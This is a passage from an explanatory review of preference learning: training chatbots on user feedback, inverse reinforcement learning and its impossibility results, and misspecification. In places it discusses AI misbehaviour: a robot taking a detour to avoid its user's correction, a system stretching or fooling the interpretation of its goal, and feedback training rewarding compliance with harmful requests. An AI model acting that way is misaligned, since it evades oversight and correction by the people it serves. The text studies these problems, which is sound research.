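Of the 19.5-point improvement from rewriting, 13.8 points (about 70%) came without the model seeing what the user had said. Users' complaints account for the remaining 5.7 points, a useful gain but smaller than the headline result suggests. Ten participants also preferred both RLHI models to the untrained one, in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. They were judging on behalf of strangers, so we don't know whether the original users would have agreed.

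The last column shows that a profile hardly helped the untrained model but raised the personalisation score of the model trained on rewrites by 8 points. This suggests that training taught the model to follow profiles in general, and that the model gets a particular person's preferences from the text of the profile.

### Using the next message as hindsight

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on users' follow-up messages, without profiles or pairs of replies. They show the model the conversation again with the user's next message added, and ask it to use that message to guide its answer. Then they compare the probability of each word in the original reply with and without the message. In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to "Is water wet?", the chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user writes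 "I said YES or NO only." With that message included, the words after "YES" become less probable, so training makes the model less likely to add them next time.

They trained four small models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model improved a little at following instructions, coding and creative writing. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but it got slightly worse at maths and coding. When they trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat instead of conversations chosen for their feedback, its gains shrank to around 1 point and its maths and coding score fell slightly.

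The method can also adapt to one user's preferences, though the user in this test was another language model, prompted with a one-paragraph description of what to like. The description favoured short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 exchanges, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the trained model adapted to the new ones. The model that played the user also judged the results. Real people are less consistent and would probably not state their preferences so reliably.

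Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a derivation that connects their method to IRL. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the chatbot's reply and $o$ the user's next message. They assume that the user is Boltzmann-rational in choosing what to say, and that the language model updates on the message by Bayes' rule:

$$P(o \mid x, y) \propto P(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y,o)} \qquad\qquad \pi(y \mid x, o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, P(o \mid x, y)$$

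Here $\pi$ is the language model's policy and $r$ is the user's hidden reward. These assumptions imply that the average training signal for a reply equals the user's reward for it minus a normalising term, so the method arguably maximises the user's reward without modelling it explicitly.

They call the assumptions idealised, and the second one causes a serious problem. Bayes' rule gives the reply that probably led to the message, which may not be the reply the user would have liked. Suppose the model is equally likely to give a right and a wrong reply, and users write "That's wrong" after 10% of right replies and 90% of wrong ones. A model that followed Bayes' rule would react to the complaint by raising the probability of the wrong reply from 0.50 to 0.90, and training would then reinforce the reply that the user had complained about. The method works in practice because the language model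 instead treats the complaint as a request to do better. That is a good reason to use the method, but the derivation doesn't show that it recovers anyone's reward function.

### Purchases and remarks

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on customers' purchases and remarks, using records from Jingyan, the assistant on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. They first used reinforcement learning on sessions that ended in a purchase, rewarding the model more the higher it ranked the purchased item. Then they trained it on customers' remarks by a method much like Kleine Buening and colleagues', in which a copy of the model that has seen the customer's next message corrects the one that hasn't.

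| Training | Purchased item ranked first | Problem in the remark resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Remarks only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then remarks | 42.1% | 60.2% |

The model used purchases to learn what people buy and remarks to learn how to answer them, with little overlap between the two. This fits the earlier finding that words and actions are useful for different things, but the result is weaker than it looks because the remarks hardly affected how the model ranked products. A learner that fully combined the two sources would use a remark about price to improve its ranking.

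The kinds of remark customers made may explain this. DeepSeek-V3.2, the language model that sorted the remarks, classed 66% as requirements that the assistant could have worked out from the customer's profile, the context or common sense. Another 24% simply rejected the suggestions, and 8% pointed out that the assistant had ignored a stated requirement. Only 2% (176 of 8,249) compared products, and comparisons are the most likely to show how much of one thing a customer would give up for another.

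### Where the learned preferences are kept

Most of these systems don't produce a reward function that anyone could look at. DPO does define one implicitly. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $c$ is a constant, the trained model behaves as if replies had the reward

$$\hat r(x,y) = c \,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

up to an amount that is the same for every reply to a given request. If training raises the probability of a formal email from 0.2 to 0.8, and lowers that of an informal one from 0.8 to 0.2, then with $c$ = 1 the formal email scores 1.39 and the informal one −1.39. An engineer can calculate these scores, but they don't show whether the user likes formality, has a strict boss, or was writing to a bank that day. To find out, the engineer would have to try many different requests and look for a pattern.

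A separate reward model is easier to reuse, because it can score replies from any language model, but it is usually a neural network and no easier to read. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls the opacity of learned rewards a key limitation of this kind of training, and suggests using IRL to interpret them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies IRL to transcripts of AI companions talking to vulnerable users, and infers the "effective reward" that best explains the chatbot's replies. This reward may differ from the objective that the chatbot's developers trained it on. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) show that a learned reward can be readable. They use language models to write the reward as code that people can inspect, although they learn it from expert demonstrations and not from conversation.

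*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, GOOD, that stores preferences in plain language as a list of possible goals, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". When the user says "I'd like something sweet", a language model role-plays a person with each goal in turn, and the system computes how probable those words would be. If the probabilities were 0.03 for cocoa and 0.001 for noodles, and the system had started out giving each goal a probability of 0.50, it would raise cocoa to 0.97. The language model also role-plays someone with no particular goal. If the user's words are more probable for that person than for a person with any of the listed goals, the system requests new goals to add. GOOD can therefore extend its own list, unlike the earlier method that took the probability of a request from GPT-3, which needed a fixed list of four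 gems.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on ten simulated grocery shoppers and five simulated household tasks. It clearly beat a version that asked a language model which goal was most likely instead of calculating probabilities. But human raters found no significant improvement over a system that kept no list of goals and simply read the whole conversation before acting. The advantage of keeping a list is that a user could read it and object, but the experiment didn't test this.

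| System | What it keeps | How someone could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on rewritten replies (Liu and colleagues' experiment) | A changed policy | Train it again |
| DRIFT | A changed policy | Train it again |
| RLHI | A written profile, and a policy that has learned to use profiles | Edit the profile |
| Hindsight training | A changed policy | Keep complaining |
| JD.com shopping assistant | A changed policy, which also reads a customer profile from the platform | Train it again, or edit the profile |
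| GOOD | A list of goals in words, with a probability for each | Edit the list |

A developer can also give a user's profile or list of goals to a different language model. If the preferences were learned by changing the policy instead, the developer has to train the new model on the old conversations or on the old model's replies.

### Do these systems answer the complaint about IRL?

The objection to standard IRL was that it has no observation model for a sentence. GOOD gets one from a language model. The other systems use the language model's understanding of a user's complaint to produce a better reply, but they don't estimate how probable the complaint would have been if the user had wanted something else.

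For a chatbot that only has to give better replies, this shortcut is reasonable. Its main drawback is that the system can't represent uncertainty about why someone made a remark. A person who writes "shorter, please" may always like short answers or may be about to catch a train. A Bayesian learner would keep both explanations open until it had more evidence, but a system that trains on the remark gives slightly shorter replies either way. The language model also classifies remarks as real preferences or noise using assumptions from its own training rather than anything in the log.

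Most of the training methods also use a message only as a comment on the reply before it. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated messages produce almost no training signal, which they count as an advantage because a change of subject does no harm. But someone who mentions that their mother uses a wheelchair and is moving in with them has said something important about which flats would suit them, even if the chatbot's last reply was on another subject. The profiles in RLHI could record a remark like that, since they draw on the user's whole history, but Jin and colleagues mostly describe preferences about the replies, such as whether users like expert or beginner detail and a serious or casual tone.

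### Who speaks up, and why

The people who comment on a reply are an unrepresentative sample of those who read it. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or rank replies when asked, and note that those who do often hold strong opinions. Remarks within a conversation are more common, but they also come from only some users. Of roughly 20,000 WildFeedback conversations, Kleine Buening and colleagues excluded about 6,000 because the user wrote nothing after the first reply. Some of those users probably stopped because they had what they wanted, and others because they gave up.

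Suppose 100 people get a long answer, which 80 of them like and 20 find too long. If 5% of the satisfied people say thank you and half of the dissatisfied ones complain, the log will contain 4 thanks and 10 complaints. A learner that treated those 14 messages as typical would estimate that 71% of people want shorter answers, when only 20% do. It could correct the error if it had the two response rates, but these training methods have no observation model of when people speak up.

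Liu and colleagues found that messages leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare chatbots, they noticed users praising a model for going along with harmful requests in order to encourage it. Rewarding every reply that users praise would therefore teach a chatbot to go along with some harmful requests. Learning from complaints could do the same if people complain about refusals, although Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints. Wang and colleagues tested their trained models and found no increase in toxicity or in vulnerability to harmful requests. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to manipulate the model.

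Researchers deal with noise mainly by filtering, and RLHI depends heavily on it. When Jin and colleagues trained on all the rewrites, the model improved by only 2.5 points on their test of real users' conversations, compared with 23.4 points when reward models had removed the poor rewrites. They count feedback "misaligned with common expectations" as one kind of noise. Some of that feedback is surely junk, but the description also fits unusual preferences, so a filter based on what most people like could remove the evidence that a particular user is different.

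### Liking a reply and getting what you want

In most of these studies, the reward is a score for a reply, given the conversation so far, whereas in the lunch example it was a number for each place the woman could be. People can be pleased with a reply that doesn't get them what they want, such as a confident recipe that turns out not to work, and annoyed by one that correctly tells them their flight has left. A chatbot that talks to the same person every day may also change what that person wants, which makes their later satisfaction even harder to interpret.

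Purchases are closer to what people want from the world, since customers have to pay, but they still need interpreting. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a customer asks for a birthday present for a friend and buys a box of preserved roses. The trained assistant ranks the roses first, which counts as a success. The purchase is evidence of what the customer thought the friend would like, but little evidence of the customer's own taste or of whether the friend was pleased.

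In another example, a customer wants a set of clothes delivered the same day. The original assistant offers sets that it says can arrive today, then lists each one as arriving tomorrow. The customer neither replies nor buys anything, and the researchers treat this as a complete rejection. The trained assistant acknowledges the deadline, says it has filtered the products accordingly and mentions 30-minute delivery, so DeepSeek-V3.2 marks the problem as resolved. Yet two of its three suggestions come from brands that the original reply had listed as arriving tomorrow, and nothing in the example shows they would arrive sooner. JD.com presumably has delivery and return records that could settle such questions, but the training data includes nothing after the purchase.

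## Would complete data settle what a person wants?

Many of the difficulties so far came from missing data. In Christiano's *easy goal inference problem*, no data is missing. A learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

Speaking is one of the things people do, so the table includes everything they say. For the woman at the corner, it lists her answer to any question about lunch, her complaint about any reply a chatbot might give her, and what she would do if the park had a roof. A larger log or a longer interview only fills in more of this table. If the whole table doesn't determine what she wants, collecting more data of these kinds can't settle the question.

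Christiano thought the problem was wide open, even for someone making simple decisions in a toy world. The table lets a machine do exactly what the person would do, mistakes included. If a taxi driver takes a slow road every day, a machine that copies the driver takes it too. To drive better, the machine needs information about whether the slow road is a bad habit or the driver likes the view. An IRL method gets this information from its model of human error, which is why Christiano calls that model "the main affair". Researchers can't choose it by the usual test of which model predicts behaviour best, because even perfect predictions don't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

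### Rational, anti-rational and indifferent

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the complete table is compatible with every possible reward function. They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the process that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and lapses. A learner with the whole table knows the policy $\pi$ and looks for a pair that produces it:

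$$p(R) = \pi$$

Whatever $R$ is, one planner that fits simply ignores it and always produces $\pi$. The policy therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose the woman turns left, towards the noodle bar, on 88% of days. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of noodles | Value of the park | How she chooses | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly rational | 1 | 0 | β = 2 | 0.88 |
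| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | β = −2 | 0.88 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Turns left on 88% of days, whatever she likes | 0.88 |

The anti-rational woman dislikes noodles but usually makes the choice that is worse for her. Her rewards and her β both change sign, and the two changes cancel in the Boltzmann formula. The same cancellation works for any planner. Let $-p$ be the planner that maps each reward function to the policy $p$ would produce for its negative. Then $-p$ with the reward function $-R$ produces the same policy as $p$ with $R$.

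Armstrong and Mindermann describe another explanation, in which nobody ever makes a mistake. People always take the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else.

Asking the woman doesn't help. Suppose a colleague offers to fetch her lunch and she says "noodles, please". If she is anti-rational, she has again picked the option she likes least, and if she is indifferent, she has said what she always says. Any given action or remark is equally probable under all these explanations, so a Bayesian learner's relative belief in them never changes. Watching her in other surroundings helped when the bakery moved, but it doesn't help here because the table already covers them all.

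To choose between the explanations, the learner needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about which behaviour expresses values and which is error. Nobody can derive such an assumption from behaviour alone. One example is requiring β to be positive. Nothing the woman does or says supports this requirement, even though it seems too obvious to need a defence.

Acting without any such assumption is risky. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy a machine follows, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half the maximum. Suppose one lunch is worth 1 to the woman and the other −1, and the machine doesn't know which is which. Ordering the wrong one gives a regret of 2, the difference between the two values. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

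### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. The theory that the woman is anti-rational looks contrived, so we might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function, which is a standard mathematical definition.

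Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is a million bits long. No explanation of her behaviour can be much shorter, because a program that outputs a planner and a reward function needs only a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function, and it will then output the policy. The indifferent explanation adds to the policy's program only an instruction to ignore the reward. That instruction might take 100 bits, so the indifferent explanation is close to the shortest possible. This holds even if the shortest program for her policy first computes her real preferences, since adding the same 100 bits still gives an explanation in which she is indifferent.

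A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how big those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation needs a figure for chocolate, another for wine, and more for every other bias. If all this takes 1,000 bits on top of the policy, the sensible explanation is 900 bits longer than the indifferent one. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the sensible explanation $2^{900}$ times less probable.

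Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation needs this extra length, but they don't prove it. They point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals change their minds about what is rational, so a sensible explanation has to contain information that the behaviour lacks. They also note that nobody has found a simple rule for extracting values from behaviour, which is weaker evidence because such a rule may still be found. But even if the sensible explanation were as short as the indifferent one, simplicity would be no reason to prefer it.

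The anti-rational explanation may need two extra minus signs. If they make it 10 bits longer, the same prior would favour the sensible explanation by about 1,000 to 1, which would be enough for most purposes. But the added length depends on the programming language, and code that searches for the smallest number is no longer than code that searches for the largest. Somebody could also design a language that gives the sensible explanation a very short name, but only if they already knew which explanation was sensible.

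### Bob the smoker

Steinhardt and Evans give a more realistic example than the anti-rational woman. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. Perhaps he is in denial about his health, or thinks he would start again whatever happened. One theory is that Bob values smoking. Another is that he doesn't, and smokes because he is addicted.

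Both theories predict that Bob will smoke in a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would not infer his true values even from an infinite series of random counterfactual scenarios. But an AI system that assists Bob needs to know which theory is right. If he doesn't value smoking, the system shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans don't consider this paternalism, because the system would be acting on Bob's values and not somebody else's.

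The table also includes what Bob says. Suppose he tells his doctor that he wishes he had never started smoking, and tells his friends in the pub that he enjoys every cigarette. He might be trying to please the doctor or impress his friends. Steinhardt and Evans say that people decide such cases using their experience of addiction and their insight into what others value, which are hard to write down as formal assumptions. Most people who have known an addict would probably believe what Bob told the doctor, but some might disagree.

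### Errors that a better model would correct

Bob's case differs from ordinary misspecification, in which the learner's model of the person is wrong and a more accurate model would fit the data better. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work has a utility of -1 for her, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing.

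Steinhardt and Evans first ran IRL with the usual assumption that Alice's only mistakes are random. After she had put off the task for six days, the model assigned a very high probability to finishing not being worth the effort to her. When she did the task on the last day, the model treated all her behaviour as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. They then allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overweight the immediate future, which makes people put off things they care about. With this change, the model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

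Alice's behaviour is evidence against the first model, under which she would normally either start at once or never start. No such evidence distinguishes the two theories about Bob. Even for Alice, the better model works only because someone decided that her impatience was a failing rather than part of what she wants.

In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a person is Boltzmann-rational did far more harm to a learner's inferences than the person's biases themselves. It compared learners that knew the person's bias with learners that always assumed Boltzmann-rationality. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes they saw both will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good.

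### How far can a small error mislead?

No model of a person will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless when the learner knows the person's whole policy. They considered two standards, one requiring the learned reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the other requiring it to rank all policies in the same order.

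| What the learner assumes | When the best policies are sure to be right | When the whole ranking is sure to be right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | Only if the assumption is exactly true | Never |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | If the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best one most often | If only β is wrong |
| The person follows the maximum causal entropy model | No simple condition | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

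The Boltzmann model is therefore much safer than assuming that people act optimally. A wrong β is harmless with complete data, although it mattered in earlier examples, where the learners had little data or were combining several kinds. If the woman turns left on exactly 88% of days, the learner will infer that she prefers noodles to the park whether it assumes β = 2, which makes noodles worth 1 more, or β = 1, which makes them worth 2 more.

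None of the three models is safe if the learner is wrong about the transition probabilities or about γ, the number that makes later rewards count for less. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. It proves that, however small the error in γ or the transition probabilities, there is no guarantee that the distance between the learned reward function and the true one will stay below 0.5, at which point the two have almost nothing in common. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that small errors of this kind would do little harm.

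Suppose someone can start a job now or take a year's course first. They discount with γ = 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.90. We can take any reward function that fits their behaviour under the learner's assumption, add 90 for enrolling and subtract 100 for finishing a year later. With γ = 0.90 the changes cancel, because 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0, so the new reward function fits equally well. But with the person's own γ, the changes add 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1 to the value of the course. If the person thinks the job is better by 0.5, a machine that has learned the new reward function and plans with the correct γ will send them on the course.

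*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* gives a similar example for transition probabilities. A person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One possible reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for a straight step to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both give 1 on average for trying to go right, and if movements to the left have the opposite values, the two predict the same behaviour. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left. A learner that wrongly models the ground as dry can't tell which of these opposite preferences the person has.

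Small errors in the observed policy can mislead the learner too. With β = 2, a woman who values noodles 0.01 more than the park turns left 50.5% of the time, and one who values them 0.01 less turns left 49.5% of the time, so a slight error in the record can reverse the learner's conclusion. This example is less worrying than the others, because getting the wrong lunch hardly matters to someone who is almost indifferent. Under Skalse and Abate's distance, the reversal is still the largest possible error, because the distance doesn't depend on how strongly people care. They show that excluding small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because a large one can consist almost entirely of amounts that cancel, like the 90 and the 100 in the course example.

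These theorems show that bad conclusions are possible, but not how often they occur. The course example needs two huge rewards that cancel, to which a learner with a sensible prior would assign a low probability. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may remove some of the worst cases, as long as the true one is not excluded.

### When small errors stay small

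Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found more favourable conditions. They represent a reward function as a list of numbers, θ, and measure the error in the learned θ. They also began with a bad case, in which actions can take any value in a range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. A model of the person can then be almost right in every state and still lead to a very large error in θ. But to construct this case, they had to make the model wrong at exactly the recorded angles, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

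Their positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. In that case,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi) \right]$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the learned list and $\theta^*$ is the true one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ predicts the person's real policy $\pi^*$, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ is larger when the person's actions make it easier to tell nearby values of $\theta$ apart. If $c = 1$ and the prediction error is 0.02, the expected squared error in $\theta$ is at most 0.04, and halving the prediction error halves that limit. More accurate models of people would then reliably lead to more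 accurate rewards.

Hong and colleagues derive a similar limit on the prediction error that a wrong γ can cause, but it can be very loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ values of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is about 7.3. A model with that much error would typically underestimate the probability of the person's actions by a factor of more than 1,000. The limit shows that the harm disappears as the error in γ shrinks to zero, but it guarantees almost nothing when γ is off by 0.01.

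In experiments by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the learner's model of a person did little harm. They simulated short-sighted and overconfident people in three grid worlds. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who misjudged the engines or were still learning. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The learned reward steadily improved as Hong and colleagues moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards a policy that imitated these players.

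However, the unknown reward in each of these tests was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there could be no large rewards that cancel each other out. Skalse and Abate also object that the proof assumes a single reward function fits best, which is rarely true, and that reward functions with similar numbers can rank policies very differently. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. Their results are encouraging for tasks where designers can describe the goal with a few numbers, but they are much weaker evidence about learning somebody's values in general.

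### Kasparov's victory

Stuart Russell, who first posed the IRL problem, has questioned whether the impossibility result matters in practice. His example is Garry Kasparov, who won one of his 1997 games against the computer Deep Blue. It would be ridiculous to suggest that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong answers in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* that he has tried to lose to his young daughter without making it obvious, and has sometimes won by mistake. We are sure about Kasparov because we know that he was world champion, playing in public, with \$700,000 at stake. But behaviour alone doesn't show that real dollars are worth wanting and Monopoly dollars, which are also coloured pieces of paper, are not.

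Russell is right that some normative assumptions are too safe for anyone to dispute, but they eliminate only the absurd explanations of behaviour and leave the ones people argue about. One such assumption might be that skilled people usually achieve what they are trying to achieve. It rules out an anti-rational Kasparov. But Bob is very good at obtaining cigarettes, so it also implies that he values smoking, which may be false.

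### Taking the assumptions from language models

Armstrong's own proposal is to get normative assumptions from language models, which are trained on much writing about what people want and where they go wrong. He told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a poor move against Deep Blue, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When the opponent was Kasparov's daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her. Both answers are sensible, but the second prompt already included the fact that he was trying to encourage her. GPT-3 was also far weaker than today's models, so its results are only a rough guide to what the approach can do.

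Language models don't refute the theorem, because the text they learn from is itself human behaviour. A species with the opposite preferences that always acted against them would have written the same text. Inferring preferences from the text therefore still requires the normative assumption that we should believe what people write about each other's motives. This assumption is useful because it replaces many separate ones about topics such as addiction, impatience and chess.

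Training also affects a model's judgements. A commenter on Armstrong's post got the same answers from a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, but the original version produced creative and mostly unhelpful replies. Some of the assumptions may therefore have come from the people who gave the feedback and the company that instructed them. And if people disagree about Bob, a model that always gives one answer hides the disagreement.

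Another commenter doubted that language models could infer goals directly from behaviour, because text connecting the two is rare and often inaccurate. The commenter suggested asking a model how someone with each possible goal would behave, then using the answers to infer the goal from observed behaviour. The system GOOD later did this with utterances. This method should work better when goals are easy to put into words, but the commenter thought people's true reward functions were probably too complex for that.

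Armstrong warns that a model's words must also mean what we mean by them. A system with the goal of "human flourishing" could stretch the meaning of "flourishing" if that were easier than helping anyone. One commenter replied that this could happen only if the system also controlled how its goal was interpreted. Another answered that the system might instead fool whatever interpreted the goal.

### Learning people's biases from data

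Perhaps a learner could infer the planner along with the reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). In grid worlds, they simulated people with five kinds of bias, including overconfidence and two forms of hyperbolic discounting, and represented the planner with a neural network.

Shah told the interviewer Daniel Filan that when the network learned the planner and the rewards together without further assumptions, the learned rewards were useless. As the impossibility result predicts, a machine that pursued them earned about zero on average, the same as it would have with random rewards.

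The researchers then tried two extra assumptions. In one version, the learner knew the true rewards in half of the tasks, so it could work out the biases there and apply them to the rest. In the other, the network began as a nearly optimal planner and changed only as much as was needed to fit the behaviour. Both versions did slightly better than assuming that people are optimal or Boltzmann-rational, when every method used the neural network. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, which hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. Better networks might fix that problem, but the learner would still need an extra assumption.

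Known rewards helped only a little more than starting with a near-optimal planner, which surprised Shah, and they are hard to obtain outside a simulation. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning and should therefore be worth twice as much. But this holds only for people who treat probabilities in line with rational choice theory, so the experimenter would have to assume part of the planner to learn the rest.

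The method also assumes that a person has the same biases in every task. Shah admitted that he couldn't state this assumption precisely, since a planner that behaved differently in each task would still technically be a single planner. In practice, the researchers relied on neural networks tending to find simple patterns. By the time of the interview, Shah mostly agreed that the Boltzmann model was a reasonable default, though he expected it to mistake systematic errors for preferences.

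### Settling for narrow tasks

Christiano accepts that IRL can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. But he doubts it will work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, because the consequences of those decisions aren't confined to one domain.

Filan would rather aim for AI systems that each do a well-defined job than ones that try to improve a person's life in general. Shah replied that jobs such as building a good city already require a broad understanding of what people want. He imagined a system that reads about planning, surveys the future residents and checks its ideas with whoever gave it the job. Watching people's behaviour would provide much less than a fifth of its information.

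A narrow system avoids some questions about Bob. A shopping assistant can order cigarettes when he asks, without deciding whether he values smoking. If it also reminds him when he is about to run out, it has started to assume an answer to that question. Narrow preferences are enough as long as people give the instructions and deal with the consequences, but they become less useful as the system initiates more.

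### Choices made after reflection

Steinhardt and Evans discuss the suggestion that people's choices are a better guide to their values when they have thought hard, consulted experts or tried out the alternatives. A learner could then give more weight to the rows of the table that record such choices. To find out whether Bob values smoking, it could look up what he would choose after three months without cigarettes and a long talk with a lung specialist. This makes the problem one of predicting behaviour again, which machine learning is good at.

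Trusting those rows is a normative assumption, but an attractive one, because it leaves the answer to Bob. But there are many ways to reflect, and they can lead to different answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Slovic and Tversky in which people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side, and other work in which the order of the questions changed people's judgements of their own values. Bob might decide to quit if he talks to the specialist first, and to carry on if he first talks to a contented ninety-year-old smoker. The method gives a convincing answer when every reasonable form of reflection leads to the same choice. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which form of reflection counts.

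Steinhardt and Evans add that it is still difficult to turn these ideas into practical algorithms that learn safely. Few people will spend three months testing each preference, so a learner would have to predict most of the results, with no reflective choices to check its predictions against.

### Reasons instead of rewards

All the replies so far assume that people have something like a reward function to find. Christiano thought cognitive science was more likely to show that the question was badly posed than to answer it. He suspected that the most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what we are looking for. One alternative view is that values are reasons that people can put into words, question and revise. On this view, the important facts about Bob are that he says he wants to see his grandchildren grow up and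 that he accepts this as a reason to stop smoking.

This view explains why conversation is so useful. In conversation, people can explain why they like long stopovers, which we can't learn from a number, and their reasons apply to situations that nobody has listed. Other people can also challenge those reasons. If Bob defends smoking by saying that his grandfather smoked until he was ninety, a friend can ask whether Bob would let his own daughter start for that reason.

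But people also give reasons that they don't act on, or that they invent afterwards to excuse what they did. The anti-rational Bob could state every one of his reasons and mean the opposite. Someone still has to distinguish Bob's reasons from his excuses, which is much the same problem as distinguishing his values from his errors.

Reasons also have to be weighed against each other before a machine can act on them. Bob may sincerely want both to see his grandchildren grow up and to enjoy a cigarette after dinner, but knowing that he wants both doesn't reveal how much of one he would give up for the other. An assistant could leave that choice to him each time. If it has to choose for him, it needs some way to compare the two, which is in effect a reward function.

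## Can the learner trust words that it can influence?

An assistant that leaves decisions to Bob has to talk to him while it works. A system that learns while it acts can influence what people say, because it chooses whether and when to ask them questions and what to tell them beforehand. Most of the methods so far treat people's words as evidence that the system doesn't influence.

### The robot that avoids its user

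In an essay on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, Christiano describes a robot that has to deliver an item from a store. It is 60% confident that its user wants the item at home and 40% confident that they want it at the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and delivering to the wrong place is worth 0. The robot uses IRL to pick the most likely reward function so far and then maximises it. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch. If the user sees the robot and wants the item at the office, they will say so, and the robot will change course.

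If the robot can predict its own behaviour, it will take a detour to avoid the restaurant. By its current best guess, home is worth 1 and the office 0. Passing the restaurant brings a 40% chance of ending up at the office, so that route is worth only 0.6. The robot would therefore accept a detour that reduced the value of the trip by up to 0.4 to avoid hearing information it needs. Weighting the two guesses by their probabilities makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Home is then worth 0.6 and the office 0.4, so passing the restaurant is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, still less than the 0.6 for going home.

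Both calculations use the robot's present beliefs to score a delivery that it will make after learning more. One of Christiano's remedies is to give the robot a goal that never changes, namely whatever the user actually wants, as estimated from all the evidence the robot will ever have. If the user says "office" and the robot goes there, the delivery now counts as 1. Asking is therefore worth 1, compared with 0.6 for going straight home. The difference is the *value of information*:

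$$\sum_u P(u)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid u] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

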